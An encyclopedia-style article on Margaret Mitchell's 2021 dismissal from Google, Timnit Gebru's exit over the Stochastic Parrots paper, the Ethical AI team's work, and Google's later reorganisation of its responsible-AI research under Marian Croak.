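# Margaret Mitchell's Dismissal from Google and What Became of the Ethical AI Team

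## The Ethical AI team and Timnit Gebru's exit

Margaret Mitchell, an American computer scientist, founded Google's Ethical AI team in 2017 and later led it with Timnit Gebru. The team's dozen or so researchers studied the social effects of artificial intelligence. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a manager ordered her to withdraw a research paper. She says she was fired, while Google says she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security policies. The two cases started a long argument over whether a company's ethics team can criticise the company and survive.

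### Mitchell and the founding of the team

Mitchell specialised in software that generates language from images. At Microsoft she worked on Seeing AI, an app that describes blind people's surroundings aloud, and chose its name. Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), a long article in Wired, is the fullest account of her career up to that year. It traces her interest in ethics to mistakes by the systems she was training at Microsoft. One described a pale-skinned figure as a "person" and a dark-skinned one as a "Black person". Another captioned a picture of a burning oil depot "great view".

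In November 2016, Mitchell moved to Google to work on such problems full time. Google had just published its first paper on fairness in machine learning, after months of internal debate about whether to work on the subject at all. Mitchell's own first paper at Google, on detecting smiles equally well across races and genders, required several rounds of meetings with lawyers. In 2017, two colleagues who wanted to make Google's products more ethical asked her to become their manager, and the team grew from there. In Bloomberg's April 2021 investigation, *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, Alex Hanna, a researcher who joined the team, said it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because Google felt "particularly magnanimous".

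Gebru was then at Microsoft. She had co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit for Black researchers in the field, and in February 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, an MIT student, published a study of commercial services that guess people's gender from photographs. The services were nearly perfect on white men and often wrong on Black women. Friends warned Gebru that Google treated women badly, and she hesitated until Mitchell offered to share the leadership of the team with her. She started in September 2018. In a December 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, Gebru recalled that two months after she started, Mitchell was about to quit and the team was close to falling apart. Instead, it grew to about 12 people. To hire two social scientists, unusual recruits for an AI lab, team members read about 300 applications themselves so that recruiters would not filter out certain groups.

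The team belonged to Google Brain, the research lab Jeff Dean had co-founded. The team's two leaders reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran of the lab. Dean, who came to head all of Google's AI research, was above Bengio. Google had other groups working on Responsible AI, its name for all its work on the fairness, safety and social effects of the technology. Simonite describes those groups as closer to the company's business priorities and the Ethical AI team as more independent and wide-ranging. The team mainly did research, but Mitchell also wanted to change products, and she sometimes wrote code for product teams herself because it was hard to get engineers for that work.

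### Three examples of its work

The team's most lasting product was probably the model card, a document of one or two pages that developers publish alongside a trained AI model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed nine sections for it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*: basic details of the model, its intended and excluded uses, the factors that may affect its performance, the measures of performance, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results matter most because a single accuracy figure can hide poor performance for a particular group of people. A card therefore reports results separately by characteristics such as age, sex or skin type, and for combinations of them.

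The paper justifies the combinations with a 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, but missed that the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factory. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a model that flags toxic comments. Google's cloud division adopted the format to tell the public, for instance, how well its face detection worked on different kinds of images.

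The second example is Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails. It tended to default to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. By Simonite's account, the Ethical AI team noticed this, one member spoke quietly to an engineer on the project, and the feature eventually stopped using gendered pronouns. In a 2018 Reuters report published by Global News, *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, a Gmail product manager instead credited the discovery to an unnamed "company research scientist". In January 2018 this scientist typed a message about meeting an investor, and Smart Compose, a related feature that completes sentences, offered "Do you want to meet him?" The engineers tried several fixes, found none free of bias and blocked gendered pronouns altogether, in Smart Reply too. Google told Mashable that it had acted before Smart Compose reached users in May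 2018. The accounts are compatible, since the scientist may well have belonged to Mitchell's team, and the Reuters report mentions that Google used bias tests from its AI ethics team. But Google did not credit the team with the change itself.

Simonite reports that the Ethical AI team also helped bring about Google's restrictions on selling face recognition, which lost the company revenue to competitors. Google's cloud division had declined to sell a general-purpose service, as ITPro reported in *Google Cloud says it won't sell general facial recognition software*, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any purpose. In October 2019, the division launched a narrow service. Barnes and Schwartz (2019), in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*, explain that it recognised only actors and athletes on a fixed list, that customers could not add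 anyone, that celebrities could ask to be removed, and that Google checked each customer by hand.

Documents from the time credit other people. *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), which Google paid the consultancy BSR to write, recommends most of these limits and names the cloud product team and Google's AI Principles teams as BSR's partners. But Parker Barnes, who co-signed the announcement, co-wrote the model cards paper with Mitchell. The evidence that her team contributed more than that comes from Wired's reporting.

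### Disputes before December 2020

The team's leaders were in conflict with management from 2018 onwards. Public knowledge of this comes mostly from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees and academics, and from Wired. Both accounts rely heavily on Gebru, Mitchell and anonymous staff. Dean declined to talk to Bloomberg, so Google's side consists of short statements from spokespeople.

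Mitchell said that she lost a promotion because colleagues had complained to human resources about her personality, and that a representative told her she was unlikable, aggressive and self-promotional. Google said it had found no evidence that anyone in human resources used those words. At a lunch meeting in late 2018, Mitchell and Gebru told Dean that women held lower positions than less qualified men and that managers left women out of meetings. Dean promised to look into the claims but disputed that Google placed women in positions that were too low and that Mitchell's treatment had to do with her sex. Gebru later got a promotion and Mitchell a different supervisor.

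In autumn 2018, Gebru and another researcher, Katherine Heller, told their superiors that people at another institution had accused a man in Dean's division of sexual harassment. About a month later, according to several of Bloomberg's sources, Dean put the man in charge of a major new project. Dean dismissed him in July 2019 for "leadership issues". When the man threatened to sue, Google's lawyers suggested that the women who had reported him hire their own lawyers. Google replied that it had opened an investigation as soon as it received the reports, and that many of the accounts given to Bloomberg were inaccurate.

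Research caused friction too. In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to use data from Waymo, Google's self-driving car sister company, to test whether the cars detected pedestrians of different skin tones equally well. Waymo asked questions for months before her group could go ahead. It said it wanted to be sure that any conclusions were "reliable, meaningful and accurate".

Some colleagues saw Gebru as part of the trouble. "Timnit's behavior was very far outside the norm," a Google researcher told Simonite. The researcher cited an argument on a mailing list in summer 2020. After a man posted enthusiastically about a new text-generating system, Gebru warned that such systems can produce racist and sexist language. When others carried on without mentioning her comment, she accused them of ignoring her. The researcher thought such scenes made people avoid her or avoid certain technical subjects. Gebru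 agrees that the exchange became heated but says it did some good. Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist who has known Dean for 30 years, vouched for him to Bloomberg. Bloomberg also reported that Dean had found extra positions for the Ethical AI team and had helped Gebru get promoted in spring 2020.

### Gebru's exit

At that last review Dean advised Gebru to work with the people at Google who were developing large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing. Google already used one, BERT, in its search engine. That September Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything about the ethical questions these models raised. Bender had not, and they decided to work on the subject together. The resulting Stochastic Parrots paper had seven authors, five of them at Google, including Mitchell. It contained no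 new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised four risks in the draft: the energy and money that training consumes, training data too large for anyone to check for abuse and bias, research effort diverted from other approaches, and text so fluent that it can deceive people.

Google requires its staff to put papers through an internal research review before publishing. Gebru submitted the paper on 7 October 2020 and had approval the next day, according to Vice. A week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names by 27 November. Kacholia would not let her see the written objections, and Bengio had to read them aloud to her. Gebru answered with six pages of comments. Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had carried out the order.

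On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one she told Kacholia she would remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise she would leave after taking time to settle her team. The other email went to a staff list for women in Google Brain and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. Gebru urged her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody in charge was held accountable for the results, and to seek pressure from outside the company instead.

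Kacholia replied on 2 December, while Gebru was on holiday, that Google could not meet the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of Gebru's email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her, and later clarified that nobody had used the word "fired". Dean told staff that Google accepted "her decision to resign".

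The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that Gebru wrote that she would leave if Google refused her terms and that Google chose the day. They disagree about whether a conditional offer to leave, with no date set, was a resignation. Bengio, her manager, knew of no resignation. Vice reported that California law treats it as a firing when an employee gives a future leaving date and the employer ends the job immediately. Gebru had asked to negotiate a date but had not given one, so that rule does not clearly settle the question.

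Dean gave two reasons for rejecting the paper in an email to staff, which Platformer also printed. The first was that reviewers need two weeks and had received the paper a day before the deadline. Gebru's colleagues responded with figures from Google's records, which Vice reported. According to those figures, most approvals came just before the deadline, and 41 percent came after it. If they are right, Google had not been enforcing the two-week rule strictly.

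Dean's second reason was that the paper ignored research on making language models more efficient and less biased. The draft listed 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found that it mentioned several such efforts and argued that they fell short. Dean may still have had a point about particular omissions, and Bender said she was open to adding references. Academics normally fix such gaps by revising the paper, though, and Gebru had asked what to revise. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues) lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether" and omits the other three Google authors from the by-line. Bender (2022) later named them in lecture slides, also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

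### The team's demands

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against Gebru's treatment. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised to review what had happened. On 16 December Hanna sent him a letter on behalf of the Ethical AI team. Bloomberg, Reuters and CNN each saw a copy, but it was unclear how many people had written it.

In its letter, the team asked Google to remove Kacholia from its chain of management. *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing* (Dastin and Dave, 2020) reported the allegation behind this demand, that she had left Bengio out of the decision on Gebru. The team also asked for apologies from Kacholia and Dean, an explanation of the dismissal, openness about research reviews and an investigation of how Google handled complaints about working conditions. It wanted Google to offer Gebru a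 more senior post and, according to CTV News' *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase*, to guarantee that nobody would suffer for having supported her. The team wrote that its research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests", as quoted in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020). Gebru did not come back, and five weeks after the letter Google announced that it had suspended Mitchell.

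## Mitchell's suspension and dismissal: what each side said and what is documented

After Gebru's exit, Mitchell led the Ethical AI team alone. At first she hoped Google would put things right, and she told Bloomberg that she had drafted an apology for Dean to make. She also publicly criticised the company and joined the Alphabet Workers Union. A little over 200 employees of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, had launched the union on 4 January 2021.

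### From the account lock to the dismissal

Pichai planned to meet leaders of historically Black colleges and universities on 29 January. As background to the meeting, Kahn (2021) reported in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* that April Curley, a diversity recruiter at Google for six years, had written on Twitter that the company fired her for complaining about its record on race and gender. An organisation that pairs students from historically Black colleges with employers then cancelled an agreement with Google.

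On Tuesday 19 January, Mitchell tweeted about the planned meeting. In the post, which Axios' *Scoop* printed, she wrote that someone with a habit of "consistently alienating Black women" could try to undo the damage, or "try to find more Black people to like you (the tokenism approach)". The same day, Gebru tweeted that Mitchell's work email seemed to have stopped working. Gebru later added that Google had not fired Mitchell "yet" but had told her to expect to be locked out for at least a few days.

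Google confirmed to Axios that it had locked the account. It said its security systems automatically lock an employee's account when they detect a problem with the login credentials, which may mean that an intruder is using them, or when activity on the account breaks a rule on handling sensitive data. Google said that the day before its statement, the systems had detected that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several external accounts. Exfiltration is the security term for moving data out of an organisation's systems without permission. Google added that it was investigating "as part of standard procedures". It did not explain whether its rule is based on the number of files, their contents, their destination or some combination of these.

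The word "yesterday" bears on Google's motives. Axios published its report on Tuesday, which puts the detection on Monday 18 January, a day before the tweet about Pichai. Fox Business' *New Google union condemns investigation of AI ethics researcher* dates Google's statement to Wednesday, which would move the detection to the day of the tweet. But Kahn quoted the same statement, which described a conversation with Mitchell "earlier today", in an article published at 7:52 on Wednesday morning in New York, before five o'clock in California. The statement is therefore much more likely to date from Tuesday. It remains odd that the first public sign of the lock came the day after the detection, since an automatic lock should follow at once. Google did not give the time of the detection or the lock.

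The Alphabet Workers Union responded on Wednesday afternoon. Its *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021) described her suspension and Gebru's exit as an attack on people who were trying to make Google's technology more ethical. The union also objected to Google's comments to the press. It wrote that the company usually refuses to comment on personnel matters, but this time had damaged an employee's reputation with allegations it was still investigating.

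Mitchell could not use her email, calendar or any other company system during the review. On 5 February, 17 days after Google locked her account, she published an email about Gebru's exit. ZDNet's *Ethics of AI* mentions that she posted the text on Google Drive, and she pinned a link to it on her Twitter page. Engadget's *What's going on at Google AI?* reproduces a long passage. Mitchell wrote that the firing, and the way Google carried it out, were "not okay", and that the same racism and sexism that AI systems absorb seemed to have fuelled it. She wrote that Dean and Kacholia had not taken responsibility for their actions, and she asked for an apology to Gebru. Engadget presents the lock as coming after her public criticism, which had begun by December, but it wrongly places this email before the lock.

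Google dismissed Mitchell on Friday 19 February. She had just tweeted that it was the end of "week 5", that she was in too much pain to say much of use, and that Gebru's firing had caused "a domino effect of trauma" for the team. Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) reports that she added "I'm fired" a minute later. Gebru wrote that the notice had gone to Mitchell's personal email address. The lockout had lasted 31 days, which most reports round up to five weeks.

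Google announced the result of its review in a statement to several outlets, and Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* quoted it in full. Google said it had confirmed "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies, including "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Dean apologised to staff the same day for his handling of Gebru's exit. A day earlier, Google had put Marian Croak, a vice president, in charge of its Responsible AI work.

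### What left Google's systems

Only Google has described the files on the record. In January it gave a rough number and a destination but did not describe the contents. Its February statement described the contents in general terms, without giving a number or destination. Google explained the violation to Reuters simply as moving electronic files outside the company, according to *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* (2021).

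In the words Axios quoted in January, Google mentioned only external accounts as the destination of the files, which could include an employee's private email or cloud storage. Axios's own description went further, saying that Mitchell had shared files with "people outside the company". Google has never alleged publicly that Mitchell gave anything to a journalist, a competitor or a lawyer.

Everything else about the files comes from unnamed sources. One told Axios in January that Mitchell had been using automated scripts to look through her own messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. When Google dismissed her, Axios described the same effort more broadly, as a search of "corporate correspondence" for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination and harassment. Sources inside Google told Simonite that Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes she had kept in her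 work Gmail account about incidents she considered discriminatory. These accounts agree on the script and its purpose but differ on whether she searched only her own mailbox or something wider. None of them mentions her sending files outside Google.

Only Bloomberg reported that Mitchell was forwarding emails to a personal Google Drive account and to other email addresses. It cited a person familiar with the situation, who said that Mitchell and Gebru had exchanged these emails about their experiences of discrimination. It is unclear whether this person also talked to Axios or Wired, so the four reports may rest on fewer than four sources.

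Mitchell's own position is harder to establish than some of the coverage suggests. In *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, Kahn (2021) wrote that Mitchell "said" the lockout followed her use of software to scan emails for discrimination against Gebru, but he did not quote her. She had not replied to his questions in January, and she did not reply to Reuters on the day of her dismissal. Kahn may have been referring to a conversation or a post, or he may have attributed to her what Axios had from its source. AIWI's *Timnit Gebru*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, also presents the purpose of the search as Mitchell's own explanation, but it appeared later and relies on published reports. Her version of the search is probably close to what the unnamed sources described, but she has given no detailed public account of what she sent and to whom.

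Google's version and the sources' version can both be true. A script that finds messages on a subject and saves each one as a separate file could produce thousands of files from a single mailbox. Copying them to a private Drive folder would trigger a rule against moving data out, whatever the purpose. The contents could also fit Google's description. Bloomberg reported that Gebru had passed on to managers the written accounts of women in Google's research division who complained of unwanted touching, intimidation and sabotage. If the emails between the two team leaders contained such accounts, they were both evidence of discrimination and other employees' private data. A research manager's mailbox would also hold unpublished work, plans and comments on colleagues' performance, much of it confidential business information.

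A systematic search would also have been in character for Mitchell, who argued from patterns and would have wanted more evidence than a few remembered incidents. Simonite describes how she had come to think about exclusion statistically, comparing how often managers left her out of meetings she should have attended with how often they invited a male colleague. In 2019 she, Gebru and two others circulated an internal document about the treatment of women in Google's research teams.

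None of this proves that Mitchell copied only such emails; she may also have copied documents unrelated to Gebru. Google could settle the question by publishing a list of the files, but it has not done so.

### Retaliation or a security breach

The dismissal has two competing explanations. One is that Mitchell broke rules that protect confidential data, and Google would have dismissed anyone who did the same. The other is that Google wanted to be rid of a critic and used the files as a pretext. Even if the breach was real, the dismissal could still have been retaliation, because a company can punish a genuine violation more harshly than usual. The test is how Google would have treated an employee who had sent out the same files but had never criticised the company.

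The timing of the account lock somewhat favours the security explanation. If the detection took place on 18 January, the tweet about Pichai cannot have caused it, though news reports mentioned the two together. An automatic rule can also flag an account without anyone selecting it. But Mitchell had been attacking Google's conduct for weeks by then, and after the automatic lock, people whom Google has not identified decided to keep her out for a month, judged her conduct and chose to dismiss her rather than warn her.

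The timing of the dismissal is weak evidence of Google's motive. Google fired Mitchell on the day Dean apologised over Gebru and a day after it reorganised the team's management. If Google wanted to end the affair, it might well have removed its remaining internal critic that week. But if it was mainly worried about its reputation, it would hardly have chosen that day, because news of the firing overshadowed the apology. The timing would also look the same from outside if a security review had simply happened to finish then.

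Google's comments to the press give more support to the view that it was retaliating. In January, while it was still gathering information, it used the word "exfiltrated", which implies a breach of the rules. The union was right that this put Mitchell at a disadvantage, since she could not look up her own files to answer. A more ordinary explanation is that Gebru had already announced the lockout to her many followers and journalists were asking about it, so silence would have left her version unchallenged. The union, which was defending one of its own members, complained about fairness and did not dispute that files had left Google's systems.

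Google's best argument is the number of files. Any security department would worry about thousands of files going to several outside accounts, because it cannot know in advance whether an employee is collecting evidence or stealing trade secrets. The figure comes from Google, and nobody outside the company has checked it. Still, Bloomberg's source, who described Mitchell's purpose favourably, also said she sent work emails to private addresses, so she probably did move company data out without permission. Whether that justified dismissal depends on what the files contained and who received them.

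Alex Hanna, from Mitchell's team, accused Google of a double standard. In a longer version of Bloomberg's story, The National (2021) quoted her as writing that Google was "a breeding ground to abusers", while it forced out people who defended their friends against discrimination. She was alluding to allegations of sexual misconduct against former executives, one of whom left with a $90 million exit package despite such claims, the New York Times had reported in 2018. The man in Dean's division whom Gebru and Heller had reported kept his job for months afterwards, whereas Mitchell lost her access at once and her job within 31 days.

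The two cases involve different kinds of evidence, despite the striking contrast between them. A harassment complaint depends on witnesses, and in this one Google's managers said they were waiting to hear from another employer. A data breach leaves logs that investigators can check. A better comparison would be with other employees who sent work emails to private accounts, but Google has released no figures on how it punishes them.

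An earlier dispute shows why some people doubted Google's reasons. In 2019 Google fired two employees who had taken part in workplace activism, Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, saying they had violated its data security policies. On 2 December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise, filed a complaint accusing Google of illegally spying on several workers involved in organising and then illegally firing these two (Abril, 2020, *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*). The complaint was an accusation, not a ruling, and Google denied wrongdoing. Nor is it evidence about Mitchell's files. But the board had accused Google of using data security as a pretext only seven weeks before her suspension, which gave her supporters a reason to suspect the same again.

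Google could have answered much of this, but it has not published the list of files, the names or number of the recipients, or the findings of its investigation. It also did not say which sections of the code of conduct Mitchell broke. Some secrecy was reasonable because the files reportedly held other people's private data, but a summary by an outside reviewer would not have exposed anyone. The evidence that Mitchell broke a security rule is fairly good, but neither side has given much evidence about why Google chose to dismiss her for it.

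### Her legal position and the move to Hugging Face

Simonite reports that Mitchell's lawyers issued a press release saying she was fired after "raising concerns of race and gender equity at Google". That wording suggests a retaliation claim, but there is no public record of a lawsuit, labour-board charge or settlement between her and Google.

The Berland case shows how such a dispute can leave a public record. After the board's complaint, Google reached a private settlement with him, which the board approved in July 2021. Fortune (2021) reported the settlement from agency records released under the Freedom of Information Act, though the terms stayed secret. Mitchell may not have had the same option, because American labour law excludes supervisors from most of the board's protection, and Google called her "this manager" in its February statement. She could have sued for discrimination or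 retaliation under other laws. She could also have settled privately without filing anything, which might have left no public record.

In March 2021, a group of Google employees published a letter that cited the treatment of Mitchell and Gebru as grounds for better legal protection for AI researchers who become whistleblowers, according to VentureBeat.

Mitchell told Bloomberg in April 2021 that her team had worked hard inside Google to help it make good decisions, and that she "did not want an adversarial relationship" and had hoped to stay for years. Her account is some evidence against the idea that she was out to harm the company, although she had an obvious interest in presenting herself this way. Neither side had changed its position by 2023, when TIME reported in an interview that she and Gebru both say they were forced out after the Stochastic Parrots paper, and that Google said it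 had fired Mitchell for violating its code of conduct.

She gave the most detail about the aftermath in Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan*, an interview published in October 2021. She said Google had left her with "no salary or severance or anything like that". US employers often make severance pay conditional on a promise not to sue, so its absence suggests she did not sign such an agreement. She first looked for a similar job at another large technology company, where she had many friends. But she needed money quickly, so she took on consulting work instead, some of it for startups, and found she could be choosier about her next employer. After years of trying to add ethical values to companies that lacked them, she wanted a company that had built them in from the beginning.

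In August 2021 Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a New York company with about 60 employees that offers free tools for building and sharing AI models. She came partly through BigScience, a project in which universities and other organisations were jointly developing a language model with more attention to ethics. The project had invited her to lead its work on data governance, including how people can consent when developers collect their writing from the internet. Her aim for the next five years was to let people contest the use of their words in training data. She also hoped that publishing model cards would become routine within a year, and noted that Facebook, Nvidia and OpenAI had started to use them. She later became the company's chief ethics scientist, according to her biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In September 2024 she testified to the US Senate's judiciary committee,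 and Mitchell (2024) describes her research at Hugging Face in much the same terms as her work at Google, as addressing difficult questions about AI and society with the goals of fairness, inclusion and safety.

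## Google's reorganisation and the departures that followed

### Ten teams under Marian Croak

On 18 February 2021, the day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google announced a new centre for responsible AI in its research division, to be led by Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. Croak held more than 200 patents, in areas such as internet calling. *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021) describes her earlier work at the company, from keeping its services running to bringing public Wi-Fi to India's railways. She had no background in AI ethics but already knew about the dispute. A few days after Gebru's exit, she had chaired a meeting at which Dean and Kacholia faced researchers and the company's network of Black employees, according to *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021).

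Croak took over ten teams, which worked on subjects from racial bias in algorithms to technology for disabled people. The Ethical AI team moved from Bengio to her, and a source told Grant and Bass that Kacholia would no longer oversee its researchers. Google had then met one of the team's December demands, that Kacholia be removed from its management chain. But the team also lost Bengio, whom its two leaders had considered an ally, and still came under Dean, to whom Croak reported. Croak told staff that Google wanted a manager who could concentrate on the area, which had been only a small part of Bengio's job.

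Google and its staff gave different figures for the number of teams merged. The company said ten in February and May 2021, then "dozens" at the end of that year. In 2022, Tulsee Doshi, the new organisation's head of product, said five or six. They may have been counting units of different sizes, but the inconsistency is a reason not to read much into Google's other numbers.

In a video, Croak said the field was full of conflict over whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and that she wanted people to discuss it "in a more diplomatic way". She named nobody, but many listeners would have thought of Gebru. VentureBeat pointed out that the video and the accompanying article did not mention Gebru or Mitchell, or include large language models as a subject for the centre. Gebru, who had once confided in Croak, told VentureBeat it was "incredibly hurtful" to see her legitimise what Dean and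 his subordinates had done.

Several members of the Ethical AI team learned of the change from Bloomberg's report on the evening of 17 February. Mitchell was still locked out of her work email and could not have read an internal announcement. Hanna complained that the team had started the process by asking for a reorganisation and was then the last to hear of it. A colleague who asked not to be named told Ghaffary (2021) of Recode that Croak had invited the team to help draft a charter, then "disappeared for a month or two" before presenting the finished organisation. Croak told the team there had been a miscommunication about the announcement, which may explain why they heard late but not why they had no part in the design. The National reported that Dean told a staff meeting he had not meant to "punish anyone" with the reorganisation.

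### Dean's promises of 19 February

Google finished its review of Gebru's exit on the day it dismissed Mitchell, but did not publish the findings. Dean sent staff a memo with an apology and four changes, which Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) summarised. Google would partly tie the pay of vice presidents and more senior executives to diversity goals, simplify its process for publishing research, hire more people to work on keeping employees, and introduce a procedure for sensitive departures. Dean wrote that Google should have handled the situation "with more sensitivity", but did not apologise to Gebru directly. She commented on Twitter that Google was now promising some of the things she had presumably been fired for requesting, "without holding anyone accountable", according to The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher*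 (2021).

At the staff meeting that same day, Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said a consulting firm would audit racial equity in the AI organisation, reviewing how its practices affect people of different races. She expected recommendations "that are going to be pretty hard".

In its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), Google wrote that after "a prominent researcher left", it had made research reviews more consistent and transparent, appointed human resources specialists to examine certain sensitive exits, and more than doubled its retention team. It also said it now evaluated all vice presidents on diversity and inclusion.

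Google nominally carried out most of the list within a year. The only figure it gave was the doubling of its retention team, and it did not give the team's original size. It also did not say how much of an executive's pay depended on the diversity evaluation, or whether its new specialists had ever stopped or changed a dismissal. The measures did not address the Ethical AI team's main demands still open in June, which were a public commitment to academic freedom, clear rules for research review, apologies to Gebru and Mitchell, and an offer to give both women their old jobs back.

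### Research review after 2020

Google had tightened its research review in 2020, starting in June according to three employees. Researchers who wanted to study a "sensitive topic" first had to consult the company's lawyers, policy staff and public relations team. A Reuters investigation, carried by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), listed some of the dozens of topics, including China, Israel, the oil industry, Covid-19, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services, which was close to the Ethical AI team's main work. Reuters could not establish whether the Stochastic Parrots paper had gone through this additional check.

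Reuters found three other papers that changed after Google's reviewers intervened. One was about software that recommends videos and other content. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft had warned that such systems can spread disinformation, treat people unfairly and contribute to political polarisation, whereas the published version said they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". In the second paper, according to one source, the researchers toned down a remark about Google Translate's mistakes.

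The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. Google's review of it involved more than 100 emails. On 8 February 2021 one of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, wrote to hundreds of colleagues about "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), another Reuters report, described the email. The lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also made the authors delete references to Google technology, the finding about copyrighted content, and the words "breach" and "sensitive". Google replied that it had no objection to the subject and had edited the paper thoroughly because it used some legal terms inaccurately.

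Google's explanation works for "breach", which has a legal meaning, but less well for "concerns" and "dangers", which are ordinary words. A lawyer might still prefer milder words, since a plaintiff could quote a company's own paper against it in court. But the lawyers would then have been controlling the tone for legal reasons, which was Carlini's complaint.

Dean admitted at the February meeting that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Johnson said that by the end of June researchers would fill in a questionnaire to assess a project's risks, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean also defended his objection to the Stochastic Parrots paper, saying he welcomed research on the environmental costs of AI but not figures that were "off by close to a factor of a hundred" when better ones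 existed. Gebru responded that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the paper behind those figures, though citations alone don't show that the figures were right.

The rules may not have improved much. Hanna, who worked under them until February 2022, called the process "arduous" and "arbitrary", because the outcome could depend on which reviewer received a paper. In June 2022, Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had changed the process, although it had announced the change in its 2021 progress update. Hanna was a critic with a grievance, but Google could easily have contradicted her by publishing the new rules or the number of papers its reviewers had altered.

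### The promise of 200 researchers

On 11 May 2021, Croak said at a Wall Street Journal event that new hires would bring her team to 200 researchers. The newspaper's article, which Kanebridge News reprinted as *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, described this as a doubling "in the coming years". That implies the team had about 100 researchers at the time. Croak also said that Pichai had promised a larger operating budget, but she gave no amount or deadline.

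The announcement surprised at least one member of the team. Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the team, told Tech Brew that hiring under such conditions was "nothing but posturing". Baker argued that executives who would block or fire anyone they found threatening could not restore Google's credibility by adding staff. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise the 2018 Google employee walkout, feared the company would hire people who asked no awkward questions. Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021) takes its title from her first reaction.

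At the end of 2021 Google wrote that Croak's organisation was "growing to 200 experts", so it had not yet reached that number. In March 2022 *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022), an article on Google's website, mentioned "more than 200 people", but that total included a second organisation, the Responsible Innovation team under Jen Gennai, which checked whether products complied with Google's AI Principles. The total may also have included staff who were not researchers. It therefore does not show that Croak had reached the 200 researchers she had promised in her own team. Google had also moved the accessibility team out of her organisation in the meantime, which makes the two figures harder to compare.

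Croak's team had probably grown all the same. If it still had only 100 members in March 2022, Gennai's must have grown from half a dozen full-time employees in 2018 to more than 100, which is possible but would have been remarkable. If Gennai had 40 of the more than 200 people in the two teams, for example, Croak had more than 160. Google gave no separate figures, and some of the growth may have come from transfers instead of hiring.

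A year after Google promised to double its AI ethics team, Hanna told Tech Brew, "That definitely hasn't happened" (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light*, 2022). Croak answered that Google was "continuing to grow our teams working on Responsible AI" and increasing its investment, but the company refused to give numbers for staff or funding. Hanna and Croak may both have been right, since a team can grow without doubling. Hanna had left four months earlier, and Google had never promised to finish within a year. Still, her denial was specific, and Croak's reply did not contradict it.

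More staff would not necessarily have given the researchers more influence over products. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's organisation whom Google had just placed on leave, told Tech Brew that teams such as Search and Ads did not need the organisation's approval. He said that if his colleagues could not persuade a team that ethics would improve its product, the team went ahead without them. He still thought Google was "heading in the right direction". Croak cited as a success an app that detects abnormal heart rhythms from a fingertip. Her staff had helped to find that it made more errors on darker skin, and the developers had to address this before releasing it. But that same month, critics attacked Google over a dermatology app because its test data contained far too few images of dark skin.

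### The Ethical AI team without its leaders

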